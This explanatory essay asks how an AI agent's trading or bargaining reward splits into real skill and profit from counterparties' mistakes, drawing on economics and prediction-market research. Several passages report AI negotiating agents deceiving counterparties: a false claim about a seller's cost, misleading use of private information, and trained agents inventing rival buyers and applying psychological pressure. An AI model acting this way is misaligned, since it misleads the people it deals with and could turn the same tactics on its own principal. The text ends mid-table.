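# Competence and the exploitation of others' errors in AI agents' rewards

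## What does it mean to earn reward from someone else's mistake?

An AI agent that trades, bargains or competes can score well because it is good at the task, or because the other party is weak, rushed or misinformed. Usually both play a part, and a single profit figure does not show how much each contributed. The difference matters most when developers also use the score to train the agent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it.

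An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training agents by trial and error. After the agent acts, its environment returns a number, called the reward, and the training procedure reinforces the actions that led to high reward, making them more likely in future. For a trading agent, the reward might be the change in its account balance. For a bargaining agent, it might be the price it got minus what the goods cost. Neither reward depends on why the agent made the money. Similarly, a program that learns noughts and crosses against a careless opponent will learn to set traps that a careful opponent would notice, and it earns full reward for the wins.

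A counterparty is the person or agent on the other side of a trade, bargain or game. Some dealings are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, as in a bet between two friends. Others are positive-sum, meaning that both sides can end up better off, as when someone sells a bicycle to a neighbour who will ride it more. The price is a zero-sum part of most positive-sum deals.

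### One bargain, two buyers

Suppose a seller has an item that cost 40 and meets a buyer who values it at 100. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off. The surplus, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, is 60. A competent buyer rejects a price of 95 but pays 70, while a hurried buyer accepts 95.

| Buyer | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
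| Hurried | 95 | 55 | 5 | 60 |

The seller's reward nearly doubles with the hurried buyer, but the extra 25 is a transfer from the buyer, so the two together are no richer. Economists call increasing the surplus value creation and taking a larger share of it value capture. Charging 95 is value capture. To create value, the seller would have to cut its cost to 30, for example, or improve the item until it was worth 120 to the buyer.

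Accepting 95 is a counterparty error, meaning a choice that leaves the counterparty worse off, by its own goals, than a competent choice open to it would have. The buyer still gains 5 at that price, so accepting is an error only because the buyer could have had the item for 70 by holding out or going elsewhere. The example assumes that the buyer had no need to hurry. If the buyer would have lost more than 25 by waiting for the lower price, accepting 95 would have been the right choice, so a high price alone does not prove exploitation.

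The words "by its own goals" also matter, as a test of AI shoppers illustrates. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Spending the extra $146 is not clearly a mistake, since Phi-4 Mini gave heavy weight to quality and some travellers would want that. Five other models, all small, chose the first hotel listed between 88 and 100 percent of the time, and kept doing so when Kireyev swapped the order. No traveller's preferences about price or quality could explain this, and a booking site can decide what these models buy by choosing which hotel to list first.

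Some errors can be identified without deciding what a good price would be. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes tried to accept deals at a loss, although it had access to its own value or cost. Subtler errors need a benchmark, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) takes one from game theory, the outcome that fully rational bargainers with the same information would reach. It uses this benchmark to classify an agent's conduct as creating value, transferring it to the other party, or destroying it through delay or acceptance of a losing deal. Value can also be destroyed in the 40/100 bargain, where the whole surplus of 60 is lost if the seller insists on 95 and a competent buyer leaves.

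The gain from counterparty error is the part of an agent's reward that would disappear if competent counterparties replaced the actual ones. For a seller who gets 95 from a hurried buyer but would have settled for 70 with a competent one, this gain is 25. The figure depends on what a competent buyer could have done, which competition changes. Brandenburger and Stuart's *Value-Based Business Strategy* defines a firm's added value as, roughly, the amount by which total surplus would shrink without that firm, and shows that under certain conditions a firm can capture no more than this. Suppose the first seller has a cost of 40 and a second seller has a cost of 50. Without the first seller, the surplus would fall from 60 to 50, so the first seller adds only 10, and a competent buyer will pay it at most 50. A hurried buyer who never looks at the second seller may still pay 95, in which case at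 least 45 of the first seller's profit of 55 comes from the buyer's error.

### Trading through an order book

Much trading involves no conversation. An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, and a computer matches them. *Understanding Order Types* (2026), an investor bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the two basic kinds of order. A limit order trades only at a set price or better, so an investor who sets a limit of $10 to buy a share either gets it for $10 or less or does not get it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Someone who places a market order for 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00 may get 500 at that price and pay more for the rest.

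A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and one who accepts a posted offer immediately is a taker. The spread is the gap between the best prices at which one can buy and sell now. The mid price is the mean of those two prices, as defined in *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015).

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens. On 7 May 2025, one contract concerned whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3 percent in April. Anyone could buy Yes immediately for 32 cents, and the highest open bid for Yes was 28 cents, so the spread was 4 cents and the mid price was 30 cents. A patient trader could instead bid 30 cents, which would save 2 cents if someone accepted the bid but leave the trader with no contract if nobody did. For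 every Yes contract sold at 32 cents, someone else has paid 68 cents for No, and one of the two receives the combined dollar, so the trade is zero-sum in money before fees.

Takers on Kalshi make errors that other people earn from. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Market makers, the traders who keep offers posted on both sides, profit from these excess bets. Part of their income is pay for standing ready to trade, so their total income overstates what they earn from other people's mistakes.

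Traders who lose money are not always mistaken, either. In *Trading and Electronic Markets*, Harris (2015) treats investing as zero-sum when results are measured against the market as a whole, and concludes that well-informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another. They need to trade with other people, some of whom are moving savings from one year to another, passing on a risk they do not want to bear, or gambling for excitement and a story to tell. A farmer who sells at a slightly poor price to be rid of a risk loses money to a better-informed trader but may still have chosen well, like the buyer who needed the item today.

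### Three meanings of genuine competence

Someone who says that an agent's profit reflects genuine competence could mean that the agent created value, that it would still earn the profit against competent counterparties, or that it earned the profit honestly. These tend to go together in ordinary trade, which is perhaps why people conflate them, but an agent can have any one without the others.

A good poker player wins money from other players but creates none. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analysed a year of online games with more than 600,000 players. Among people who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, the most successful tenth went on to win about 5 big blinds (the big blind is a fixed forced bet) per hundred hands in the next six, and the least successful tenth lost about 6, weighted by how much each person played. *The Role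 of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2014) found a similar gap at the 2010 World Series of Poker, where players known beforehand to be strong made an average return above 30 percent and everyone else lost 15 percent on average. But winnings across all the online players averaged exactly zero before the site took its commission, and were negative afterwards. The strong player's profit also depends on having weaker opponents. Against equals, the same player has an expected profit of zero, despite being just as skilled.

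Suppose the seller posts a price of 95, says nothing false, and sells to the hurried buyer. The deal creates a surplus of 60, of which the seller earns 55, but the seller would earn 25 less from a better buyer. AI shoppers have behaved like this hurried buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models acting for customers ordered from language models acting for businesses. All the models they tried strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A restaurant's agent could therefore win orders by answering quickly, without deceiving anyone or offering cheaper or better food. When a slower restaurant would have suited the customer better, the quick answer also reduced the surplus.

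Lying, by contrast, may bring gains even against a competent counterparty. In one bargain in *Who Should Know What?*, the seller had a cost of 22.4 and the buyer had a value of 26.6, and each knew only its own number. The selling model refused an offer of 25, claiming that this was below its cost, although the sale would have gained it 2.6. In its explanation, the buying model then placed the seller's cost "somewhat above 25". It is hard to call the buyer incompetent, since it had no way to check the seller's claim.

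People are not much better at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined studies with 24,483 judges, found that people tell lies from truths correctly 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and recognise only 47 percent of lies. Professional experience does not seem to help. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than others. A liar would therefore keep much of their advantage even against an expert buyer.

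Whether lying pays is less clear for AI negotiators. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations, agents that lied more than the other side took a slightly larger share of the surplus in completed deals, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the gap between the two sides' lying. This is a correlation, so lying may not have caused the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models with private information systematically misled their counterparties but got no better price, because they also made weaker opening offers and conceded more. So a liar may do well against competent people, but current models often lack the bargaining ability to profit from a successful lie.

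People also disagree about what counts as honest. The business writer Albert Carr held that most bluffing in business is game strategy, like bluffing in poker, and does not reflect on the bluffer's character. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* includes his remark that "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches." On Carr's view, the seller who made the false cost claim did nothing improper. Most people would at least want to know whether the buyer had agreed to bargain on those terms.

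### Finding an error takes skill too

A serious objection to drawing any of these lines is that profiting from a mistake requires noticing it, which often takes more ability than routine work does. Harris points out that when uninformed traders push a price away from what an asset is worth, analysts who have worked out its value are the most likely to recognise the opportunity. Their profit comes from both other people's errors and their own careful analysis. Competition among such traders also makes prices more informative, which is useful to people who never traded with them. If profiting this way counts as exploitation, then a large part of what skilled traders do is exploitation.

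The objection is correct but incomplete. Dividing reward into skilled and unskilled would either misclassify the analyst or leave no distinction between the two categories. It is more useful to ask which skill earns the reward and where else the agent will use it.

In the 40/100 bargain, a stubborn seller asks 95 and never moves, a modest seller asks 70 of everyone, and a flexible seller opens at 95 but comes down to 70 when the buyer refuses. The stubborn seller earns 55 from a hurried buyer and nothing from a competent one, so if a share *h* of buyers is hurried, its average reward is 55*h*. The modest seller earns 30 every time. The stubborn seller therefore earns a higher average reward than the modest one whenever *h* is above 30/55, or about 55 percent. With 80 percent hurried buyers, the stubborn seller averages 44, the modest one 30 and the flexible one 50.

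If all three sellers move to a market where every buyer is competent, the modest and flexible sellers earn 30 a deal. The stubborn seller earns nothing, and each of its refusals wastes a surplus of 60. In the earlier market, where 80 percent of buyers were hurried, its average was only 6 below the flexible seller's, which gave little sign that it had learned only one tactic. The flexible seller has learned how to respond to a refusal, a skill that is more useful across markets. But it also takes an extra 25 from each hurried buyer, and its competence does not settle whether its owner wants it to treat people that way.

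The same reasoning applies to skills that work almost everywhere. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes an evolutionary procedure that kept the negotiating strategies with the highest payoff and put little or no penalty on the method. Selling agents came to use psychological pressure and mild deception, which the study attributes to the search finding such tactics more easily than equally profitable, fully truthful ones. Its example is a white lie about "another interested buyer". Inventing a rival bidder is a skill, and it may keep earning money even from competent buyers, because most buyers cannot check the claim. An agent that has learned it could also use it on the person it works for, who is often no better able to check.

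## How can a trader's profit be split into being right and getting a good price?

A trader's profit is what an asset turned out to be worth minus what the trader paid for it. Researchers split this profit in two by choosing a benchmark price that they treat as fair. The gap between the benchmark and the price paid shows how good a price the trader got, and the gap between the benchmark and the final value shows whether the trader picked the right side. The two parts always add up to the profit, but their sizes depend heavily on the benchmark.

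### How makers earn the spread and lose some of it

An older split of this kind applies to makers. Suppose the best bid for a $1 contract is 0.48 and the best offer 0.52, so that the midpoint is 0.50. A taker sells to the maker who bid 0.48. The maker has paid 0.02 less than the midpoint, and economists call this distance the effective half-spread. A few minutes later the midpoint falls to 0.49, so the maker's purchase is now only 0.01 better than the market price. This remaining 0.01 is the realised half-spread, and the 0.01 fall in the midpoint is the price impact:

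effective half-spread = realised half-spread + price impact

0.02 = 0.01 + 0.01

The University at Buffalo's *Definitions*, a short guide to measuring trading costs, uses symbols that cover both purchases and sales. Let T be the price of the trade, M the midpoint before it and M⁺ the midpoint afterwards, and let D be +1 if the taker bought and −1 if the taker sold. Then

D(T − M) = D(T − M⁺) + D(M⁺ − M)

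In the example the taker sold, so D is −1 and the three terms come to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

As Bessembinder and Venkataraman (2009) explain in *Bid-Ask Spreads*, the effective half-spread is the maker's gross revenue and the taker's cost of trading immediately. Makers lose some of this revenue through adverse selection, because some of the people who sell to them know the price is about to fall. Price impact is an estimate of that loss. The realised half-spread is what the maker has left to cover the cost of processing orders and the risk of holding assets it would not otherwise hold, and anything beyond those costs is profit.

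To split the profit, researchers must choose when to measure the later midpoint. If they measure it too soon, the price may not yet reflect any information behind the trade, and if they wait too long, unrelated news will have moved the price. Bessembinder and Venkataraman report that US rules on execution statistics use five minutes, while academic studies have used intervals from five minutes to 24 hours.

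Results can also depend on how researchers average the trades. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) applied the split to 16.4 million trades on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Its figures are for full spreads, twice the half-spreads above. With every trade counted equally, the effective spread was 2.33 cents and the realised spread 6.49 cents. Price impact was therefore −4.16 cents, so prices tended to fall after takers bought and rise after they sold. With trades weighted by number of shares, the effective spread was 2.03 cents, the realised spread 1.34 cents and the price impact +0.69 cents. Larger trades had evidently done better on this measure than smaller ones. Takers look badly informed when trades count equally and slightly well informed when trades are weighted by size, though Dubach cautions that price movements over five minutes do not prove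 that anyone had private information.

The split also depends on knowing whether the taker bought or sold. In one trade that Dubach examined, a taker bought 115 shares at 0.22, which was a good price because the most recent recorded midpoint was 0.23. A common method for guessing the direction of a trade assumes that any trade below the midpoint is a sale, so it would wrongly record this taker as selling at a bad price.

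### From the spread to the whole profit

A later midpoint is a poor end point for a maker who does not sell in the meantime. On Kalshi, Bartlett found that makers typically hold their positions until the event is decided and each contract pays 0 or 1. Using this payoff as the end point gives a split of the whole profit, which works for makers and takers alike:

payoff − price = (payoff − benchmark) + (benchmark − price)

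The first bracket is the directional component, the part of the return that comes from picking the right side. The second is the execution component, the part that comes from the price obtained. For a trader who bets against the event, the same formula applies to the price and payoff of the No contract.

Measured against the midpoint of 0.50, the maker who bought at 0.48 gains 0.02 from execution whether the contract pays 1 or 0. If it pays 1, the maker also gains 0.50 from direction, for a total profit of 0.52. If it pays 0, the maker loses 0.50 from direction, for a total loss of 0.48. If contracts like this one win 49 percent of the time, the maker averages −0.01 from direction and 0.02 from execution, for a profit of 0.01. These are the numbers from the half-spread example, with the maker's loss to better-informed sellers now shown as a negative directional component.

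### Accurate traders who lose money

*Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (Joshua Della Vedova, 2026) splits profit into direction and execution to study who makes money on Polymarket, using 222 million trades. Prediction markets suit this method because every contract ends at a known value, whereas the true value of a share is always open to argument.

Della Vedova sorted accounts, called wallets, into five types. LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, gives the rules and the number of wallets of each type for a sample from November 2022 into February 2026.

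| Type | Rule | Wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | More than 50 trades a day, or more than 1,000 in total | 73,935 |
| Sophisticated | More than $10,000 traded, across varied markets, on more than 30 days | 64,913 |
| Active retail | 10 to 1,000 trades | 1,305,716 |
| Casual | 2 to 9 trades | 421,983 |
| One-shot | Exactly 1 trade | 114,861 |

Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3 percent of the time and lost money, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of the paper. The bots picked the winning side 49.9 percent of the time and earned $133 million in total, making them the only type of trader to make money as a group.

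Silverman, Popper and Patino report in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that most individual bots still lost money. They analyzed Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025, using Della Vedova's definition of a bot, and found that most of the bots' combined profit came from 823 accounts that had each made more than $100,000. The definition depends only on how often a wallet trades, so it could include a very busy person and miss a program that trades rarely. One trader may also control several wallets, and may even use them to bet on both sides of the same event.

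Traders who are right more often than not can still lose money if they pay too much. For someone who buys one contract at a time and holds each until it settles, the average profit is the share of contracts that win minus the average price paid. To illustrate with made-up prices, a trader who is right 51.3 percent of the time at an average price of 53 cents loses 1.7 cents per contract, while one who is right 49.9 percent of the time at an average price of 48 cents gains 1.9 cents. Accuracy also depends on which contracts a trader buys. Someone who bought only contracts priced at 90 cents would probably be right about nine times in ten, even with no information beyond the market price.

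Similarly, low accuracy need not mean poor judgement. Suppose a bot bids $0.48 for a Yes contract and $0.48 for a No contract on the same event, and both bids are filled. One of the contracts must win, so the bot receives $1 after spending $0.96. It earns $0.04 whatever happens, even though it is right exactly half the time. Quantpedia describes the Polymarket bots as acting more like market makers than like people betting on outcomes.

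Della Vedova found that forecasting (how often a trader picked the winner) and execution (whether they tended to get good prices) were almost unrelated among human traders. Their shared variance, which is the square of their correlation, was less than 1 percent, so the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1.

The paper also compared each type's accuracy with the accuracy that prices implied. A contract at 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance of winning. No type beat this benchmark, including the bots, yet the bots made a profit. Traders cannot make money if they buy equal numbers of contracts, hold them to settlement and win no more often than the prices they paid imply, so at least one of these conditions must not hold for the bots. They may have bet more on their better trades, sold some contracts before settlement, or paid less than the market price used as the benchmark.

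### Does it pay to be early?

Quantpedia reports that bots entered their positions an average of more than eight days before a contract was resolved, while casual traders entered about three days before. Earlier entry accounted for about 70 percent of the bots' advantage, and the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better. According to Della Vedova, accurate forecasters tend to trade after the price has moved towards the final outcome, and the worse price costs them more than their accuracy gains them.

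The paper illustrates this with two people who both buy the winning side, one at 0.50 and the other at 0.85. The early buyer earns 0.50 and the late buyer earns 0.15. The example includes only contracts that won. Before fees, a contract bought at 0.85 that wins 85 percent of the time breaks even, as does one bought at 0.50 that wins half the time. If prices are accurate at every stage, waiting reduces the gain from each correct bet but raises the share of bets that are correct, so the average profit stays at zero.

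Late entry can therefore explain why a trader is often right and gains little each time, but it alone cannot explain a loss. Late buyers lose on average only if they pay more than the contract is worth by then, perhaps because of the spread or because the price has already risen too far. Bürgi and colleagues found that prices on Kalshi became more accurate as markets approached closing and that buyers of high-priced contracts earned small positive returns, which suggests that buying late or at a high price is not a bad deal in itself.

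The same reasoning applies to the bots. Buying early pays on average only if the early price is too low for the side the bot buys. A bot that can tell a contract at 0.50 is worth 0.52 has judged the probability well and could earn a steady profit from many such bets. But it would pick the winner only 52 percent of the time, so a count of correct predictions would barely show this skill. The contrast in the paper's title between execution and information is therefore less clear than it sounds, because some of what the paper treats as execution could be information that traders used before others did.

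Della Vedova then tested the same ideas on 14.1 million equity option contracts from CBOE, a US options exchange. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, up to an expiry date. Forecasting and execution were again separate skills, but this time accuracy and profit rose together. Della Vedova attributes this to options traders having more ways to use what they know, since they choose the strike and the expiry date as well as the direction. Someone on Polymarket who expects an event to happen can mostly just buy Yes at the going price. So the finding that more accurate traders earn less applies to simple bets like these and doesn't extend to markets in general.

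### The benchmark can reverse the answer

Della Vedova's two buyers also show how much the benchmark matters. Both hold contracts that pay 1, and the table splits their profits in different ways.

| Buyer | Benchmark | Directional component | Execution component | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, paid 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Late, paid 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| Late, paid 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

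If the benchmark is 0.50 for both buyers, they were equally right, and the late buyer got a much worse price. If the benchmark is the market price when each of them bought, they executed equally well, and the early buyer gained more from being right. Changing the benchmark moves the whole difference of 0.35 from one component to the other, even though the trades are the same and both calculations are correct.

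A sensible benchmark depends on what the late buyer could have done. Bessembinder and Venkataraman cite a recommendation to use the midpoint at the time when a trader decided to trade. If the late buyer decided to buy when the price was 0.50 but bought a week later at 0.85, the delay cost 0.35. If the buyer first heard of the event when the price was 0.85, the earlier price was never available and 0.85 is the better benchmark. Public trading records rarely show when a trader decided to trade, so researchers usually have to use the midpoint at the time of the trade.

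Another common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades over some period, with larger trades counting for more. If half the contracts in the example traded at 0.50 and half at 0.85, the VWAP would be 0.675. Both buyers would then earn 0.325 from direction, while execution would add 0.175 to the early buyer's profit and subtract 0.175 from the late buyer's. This average includes trades made after the early buyer's purchase, when the price had already moved towards the outcome.

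Della Vedova found that using VWAP created a false negative correlation between forecasting and execution. It also made execution skill look only a fifth as persistent as it was, with persistence measured by how well a trader's results in one period predict their results in the next. Errors in the benchmark could explain both effects. Under the formula, a benchmark that is too high by some amount *e* raises the execution component by *e* and lowers the directional component by *e*. When such errors vary from trade to trade and are unrelated to the trader's real skills, they reduce the covariance between the measured components by the variance of *e*, so two unrelated skills would appear negatively correlated. The errors also add noise to each trader's measured execution, which hides part of any consistent advantage.

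This matters outside prediction markets because practitioners commonly use the day's VWAP to judge trading costs, as Bessembinder and Venkataraman note. A firm that compared its traders this way could mistake a pattern produced by the benchmark for evidence that its best forecasters were bad at execution.

### Informed trading and liquidity provision in funds

Researchers who study professional investors usually split profits in a slightly different way, into those that come from knowing something and those that come from providing liquidity. Providing liquidity means being ready to trade when someone else wants to trade quickly.

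Da, Gao and Jagannathan (2008), in *Informed Trading, Liquidity Provision, and Stock Selection by Mutual Funds*, start with a standard measure of how well a fund picks stocks. The measure compares the return on each stock the fund holds with the return on stocks of similar size, valuation and recent performance, then averages the results, weighted by the size of each holding. They compare the fund's holdings at the end of successive quarters to see which stocks it kept, bought and sold. They split its stock-picking performance into four parts: recent informed trading, recent liquidity provision, positions the fund took earlier, and an adjustment for money that investors put in or took out.

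The method relies on the fact that information loses value as others learn it. Managers who know something therefore tend to trade impatiently, using up the liquidity that others provide by taking the other side of the trade. Da and colleagues checked the split on funds whose behaviour researchers already understood. Dimensional Fund Advisors, a firm known for patient trading, ran a fund that invested in very small companies, and liquidity provision was the largest part of that fund's stock-picking performance. Index funds lost money on trades that used up liquidity, because they have to buy and sell when the index changes or when investors add or withdraw money.

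An index fund that loses money in this way has not necessarily made a mistake, since its investors want it to follow the index and trading costs are part of what they pay for that. The fund that earns money from the trade may not have intended to provide a service. Da and colleagues mention funds whose rules cap how much they can hold of any one stock. Such a fund may have to sell after a sharp price rise, and its sales will probably count as liquidity provision whatever the reason for them.

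Informed trading mattered most in stocks where private information was probably common. Da and colleagues used an estimate of how often trades in a stock come from people with such information. Funds that traded stocks with high estimates outperformed funds that traded stocks with low ones by 0.53 percentage points a quarter, and most of the first group's stock-picking performance came from impatient informed trading. Past winners in that group also continued to beat past losers.

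Informed trading can depend on other people's mistakes. In the autumn of 2005, many analysts expected sales growth at Starbucks to slow because a price rise from the previous October would no longer lift the year-on-year comparison. Most mutual funds reduced their holdings, while the Putnam Voyager Fund bought more. Starbucks then reported October growth of 7 percent against an expected 3.6 percent, and its share price jumped. Da and colleagues argue that careful analysis of the sales figures would have shown that the earlier price rise explained little of the growth. If so, Putnam profited from other investors' errors, but all of its gain would be counted as informed trading under a split between informed trading and liquidity provision.

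### Faster traders

Hao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders*, used a stock exchange's records of individual orders, which identified both parties to every trade in five stocks over five days in 2010. They paired each purchase a trader made with a later sale of the same shares, or the reverse, and calculated the profit on each pair. They measured forecasting ability by checking whether a trader's buying and selling in one interval predicted the price change in the next, using intervals from one second to 30 minutes.

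Hao and colleagues found that both abilities were associated with higher profit. A one-standard-deviation increase in forecasting ability went with 1.02 to 1.19 more currency units per pair. Pairs in which the trader was the maker on one side earned about 1.3 units more than pairs in which the trader was the taker on both, and pairs with the trader as maker on both sides earned about 3.8 units more than those with the trader as maker on one. These associations come from a regression over one week, so they do not show how much a trader would gain by switching from taking to making. The data also covers only completed trades, so it leaves out the profit a patient trader misses when nobody accepts their bid or offer and the price moves away.

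Hao and colleagues review an earlier study of one high-frequency trader (a firm that trades very rapidly by computer) whose earnings from the spread offset losses on the positions it held. In another study they review, high-frequency traders acting as makers lost money before the exchange's rebates (payments for posting offers) because better-informed traders took advantage of their quotes. After rebates, they made money in large stocks.

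Takers can be the most profitable traders. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) studied 31 high-frequency firms in a US stock-index futures market during August 2010. The firms that most often acted as takers earned a median of $0.98 per contract, compared with $0.34 for those that mostly acted as makers. Patiently posting offers would have served most people on Polymarket well, but these futures traders earned more by quickly accepting other people's offers.

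Baron and colleagues also split profits by who had lost the money, which they could do because futures trading is zero-sum. Small traders lost $4.42 per contract to the high-frequency firms, while large institutions that built up positions lost $1.22. This comes closer to measuring gains from weaker counterparties than a split into direction and execution does, but it doesn't show why the counterparties lost. A small trader may have been careless, or just slower than a firm with computers next to the exchange.

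### What a good price can hide

The execution component combines several largely unrelated sources of profit. Suppose an analyst uses a benchmark of 0.50 and finds four traders who each bought at 0.45. The first left a bid in the order book for days, and a seller who needed cash that afternoon accepted it. The second bought a week earlier, when 0.45 was the market price. The third, a market maker, bought at 0.45 while offering to sell at 0.55, and earned its usual half of the spread. The fourth bought from someone who placed a market order without checking how few bids there were, and who could have sold at 0.49 with a little more care.

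All four have an execution component of 0.05. Only the last one clearly gained from a counterparty's error, and that error accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05, since a careful seller would still have accepted 0.49. The person who needed cash may have chosen well, and the person who sold a week earlier may have accepted a fair price given what anyone knew then. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know what each seller knew, how urgently they needed to trade and what else they could have done. The price and the benchmark don't include this information, so a large execution component is not evidence of exploitation.

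A small execution component does not rule out exploitation either, because other people's errors can also affect the benchmark. In the Kalshi inflation contract described earlier, Yes was on offer at 32 cents and the midpoint was 30. Suppose too many people were betting on Yes and the contract was really worth 25. A maker who sold Yes at 32 cents would expect to gain 7 cents. Measured against the midpoint, only 2 of those cents would count as execution, and the other 5 as being right about the direction.

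Bartlett found a pattern like this in Kalshi markets about particular people and companies. Makers won 63.4 percent of their contracts, gaining 16.34 cents on each win and losing 23.13 cents on each loss. Their high win rate added 5.31 cents per contract and their larger losses subtracted 3.40 cents, leaving a profit of 1.91 cents. Makers were right so often because takers bet too much on Yes, so they did not need to forecast any single event better than the market.

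## How can skill be told from luck and from payment for a service?

A trader can earn a high return without being skilled and without anyone on the other side making a mistake. The trader may have been lucky, or may have earned a fee for a service, usually keeping offers open so that other people can trade immediately. Luck tends to even out over many separate bets, so researchers test for it by estimating how often chance alone would produce the same results. Because a trader can keep earning income from a service, researchers need to know how the trader made the money to separate that income from skill.

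Many traders can be lucky at once. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares traders by the US zip code they live in. Where fewer than 40 percent of voters chose the Republicans in 2024, 33.7 percent of traders finished with a profit, compared with 50.6 percent where more than 60 percent of voters did. Profits followed the local shift towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, because the buyers of Trump contracts lived in the areas that had shifted, and Trump won. If people in Republican areas were better forecasters, profits should also have been higher wherever voters had long been Republican, and they were not.

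### Flipping a trader's bets

*Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for luck using the records of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded on 98,906 events according to The Jerusalem Post. Nechepurenko (2026) describes the method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, the test keeps the market, size, price and time of every trade but randomly chooses whether the account bought or sold. It flips all trades on the same event together, since someone who bets that Trump will win and that Harris will lose has in effect made one bet. It repeats this 10,000 times and compares the account's real profit with the simulated ones. If fewer than 5 percent of the simulated profits are as high as the real one, the account counts as a skilled winner.

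Reversing a trade at the same price turns a gain into an equal loss. The simulation therefore keeps the size of the account's result on each event and tosses a coin for the sign. If *x*₁ is the profit on the first event, *x*₂ the profit on the second and so on, each simulated total is

*s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose two traders each bet on ten events and made $100 in total. One gained $10 on every event. Only 1 of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs gives a total that high, so this trader passes easily. The other lost $10 on nine events and gained $190 on the tenth. Half of the simulations leave the $190 positive, and these all total at least $100, even if the other nine results are all losses, so this trader fails.

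| Group | Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Beat at least 95% of simulations | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Made a profit that chance could explain | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Made a loss that chance could explain | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Did worse than at least 95% of simulations | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Identified separately by how they traded | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30 percent of all gains, and lucky winners took the rest.

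The 3.14 percent figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, because up to 5 percent of traders with no skill would pass such a test by chance. Testing the same accounts on events left out of the first test gives better evidence. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44 percent also passed the second, compared with roughly 10 percent in published studies of mutual fund managers.

### What passing the test can mean

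Nechepurenko, who promotes a rival measure, points out that the test takes the trader's choice of events, bet sizes and timing as given. Passing it shows that the trader's choice of side was unusually profitable, but not why. A sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller and an official with secret information could all pass. Sports and politics each account for more than a third of Polymarket's trading volume and crypto for almost a fifth, and success in each probably depends on different abilities.

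The test cannot detect skill from one event, so it also misses people who have important information only once. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant with using classified information about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined three suspicious accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, and their test classified all three as lucky winners.

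Some other lucky winners probably have a small but real advantage. For example, a trader might make equal bets at about 50 cents and gain 2 cents per contract on average. Each contract wins or loses about 50 cents, so chance hides the advantage for a long time. The trader would need to bet on about 1,700 separate events to have an even chance of passing the test.

Conversely, if the test works as Nechepurenko describes, it can favour people who buy near-certainties. Suppose a trader with no skill pays 95 cents for contracts that win 95 percent of the time. The average profit is zero, but over ten events there is a 60 percent chance that every contract wins. With ten small gains, the trader passes just as easily as the person who made $10 ten times. This problem shrinks as the number of events grows. But someone who always bets this way could pass twice, so part of the 44 percent may reflect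 this habit rather than skill.

### Betting on whether and betting on when

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applied a similar test to predictions of whether an event will happen and predictions of when. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a contract that paid $1 if the US struck Iran by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one with a 31 December deadline cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year but unlikely that week. The US struck on 28 February.

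Let *p* be the price of the contract with the early deadline and π the price of the one with the latest deadline. Let *y* and *Y* be their payoffs, each 0 or 1, and let *G* = *p*/π, the market's probability that the event will happen by the early deadline if it happens at all. The profit on one early contract is then

*y* − *p* = *G*(*Y* − π) + *Y*(*y* − *G*)

The first term covers whether the event happens at all, and the second covers its timing. For someone who bought the February contract at 20 cents, *G* is about 0.27.

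| What happens | Profit from whether | Profit from when | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by 28 February | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
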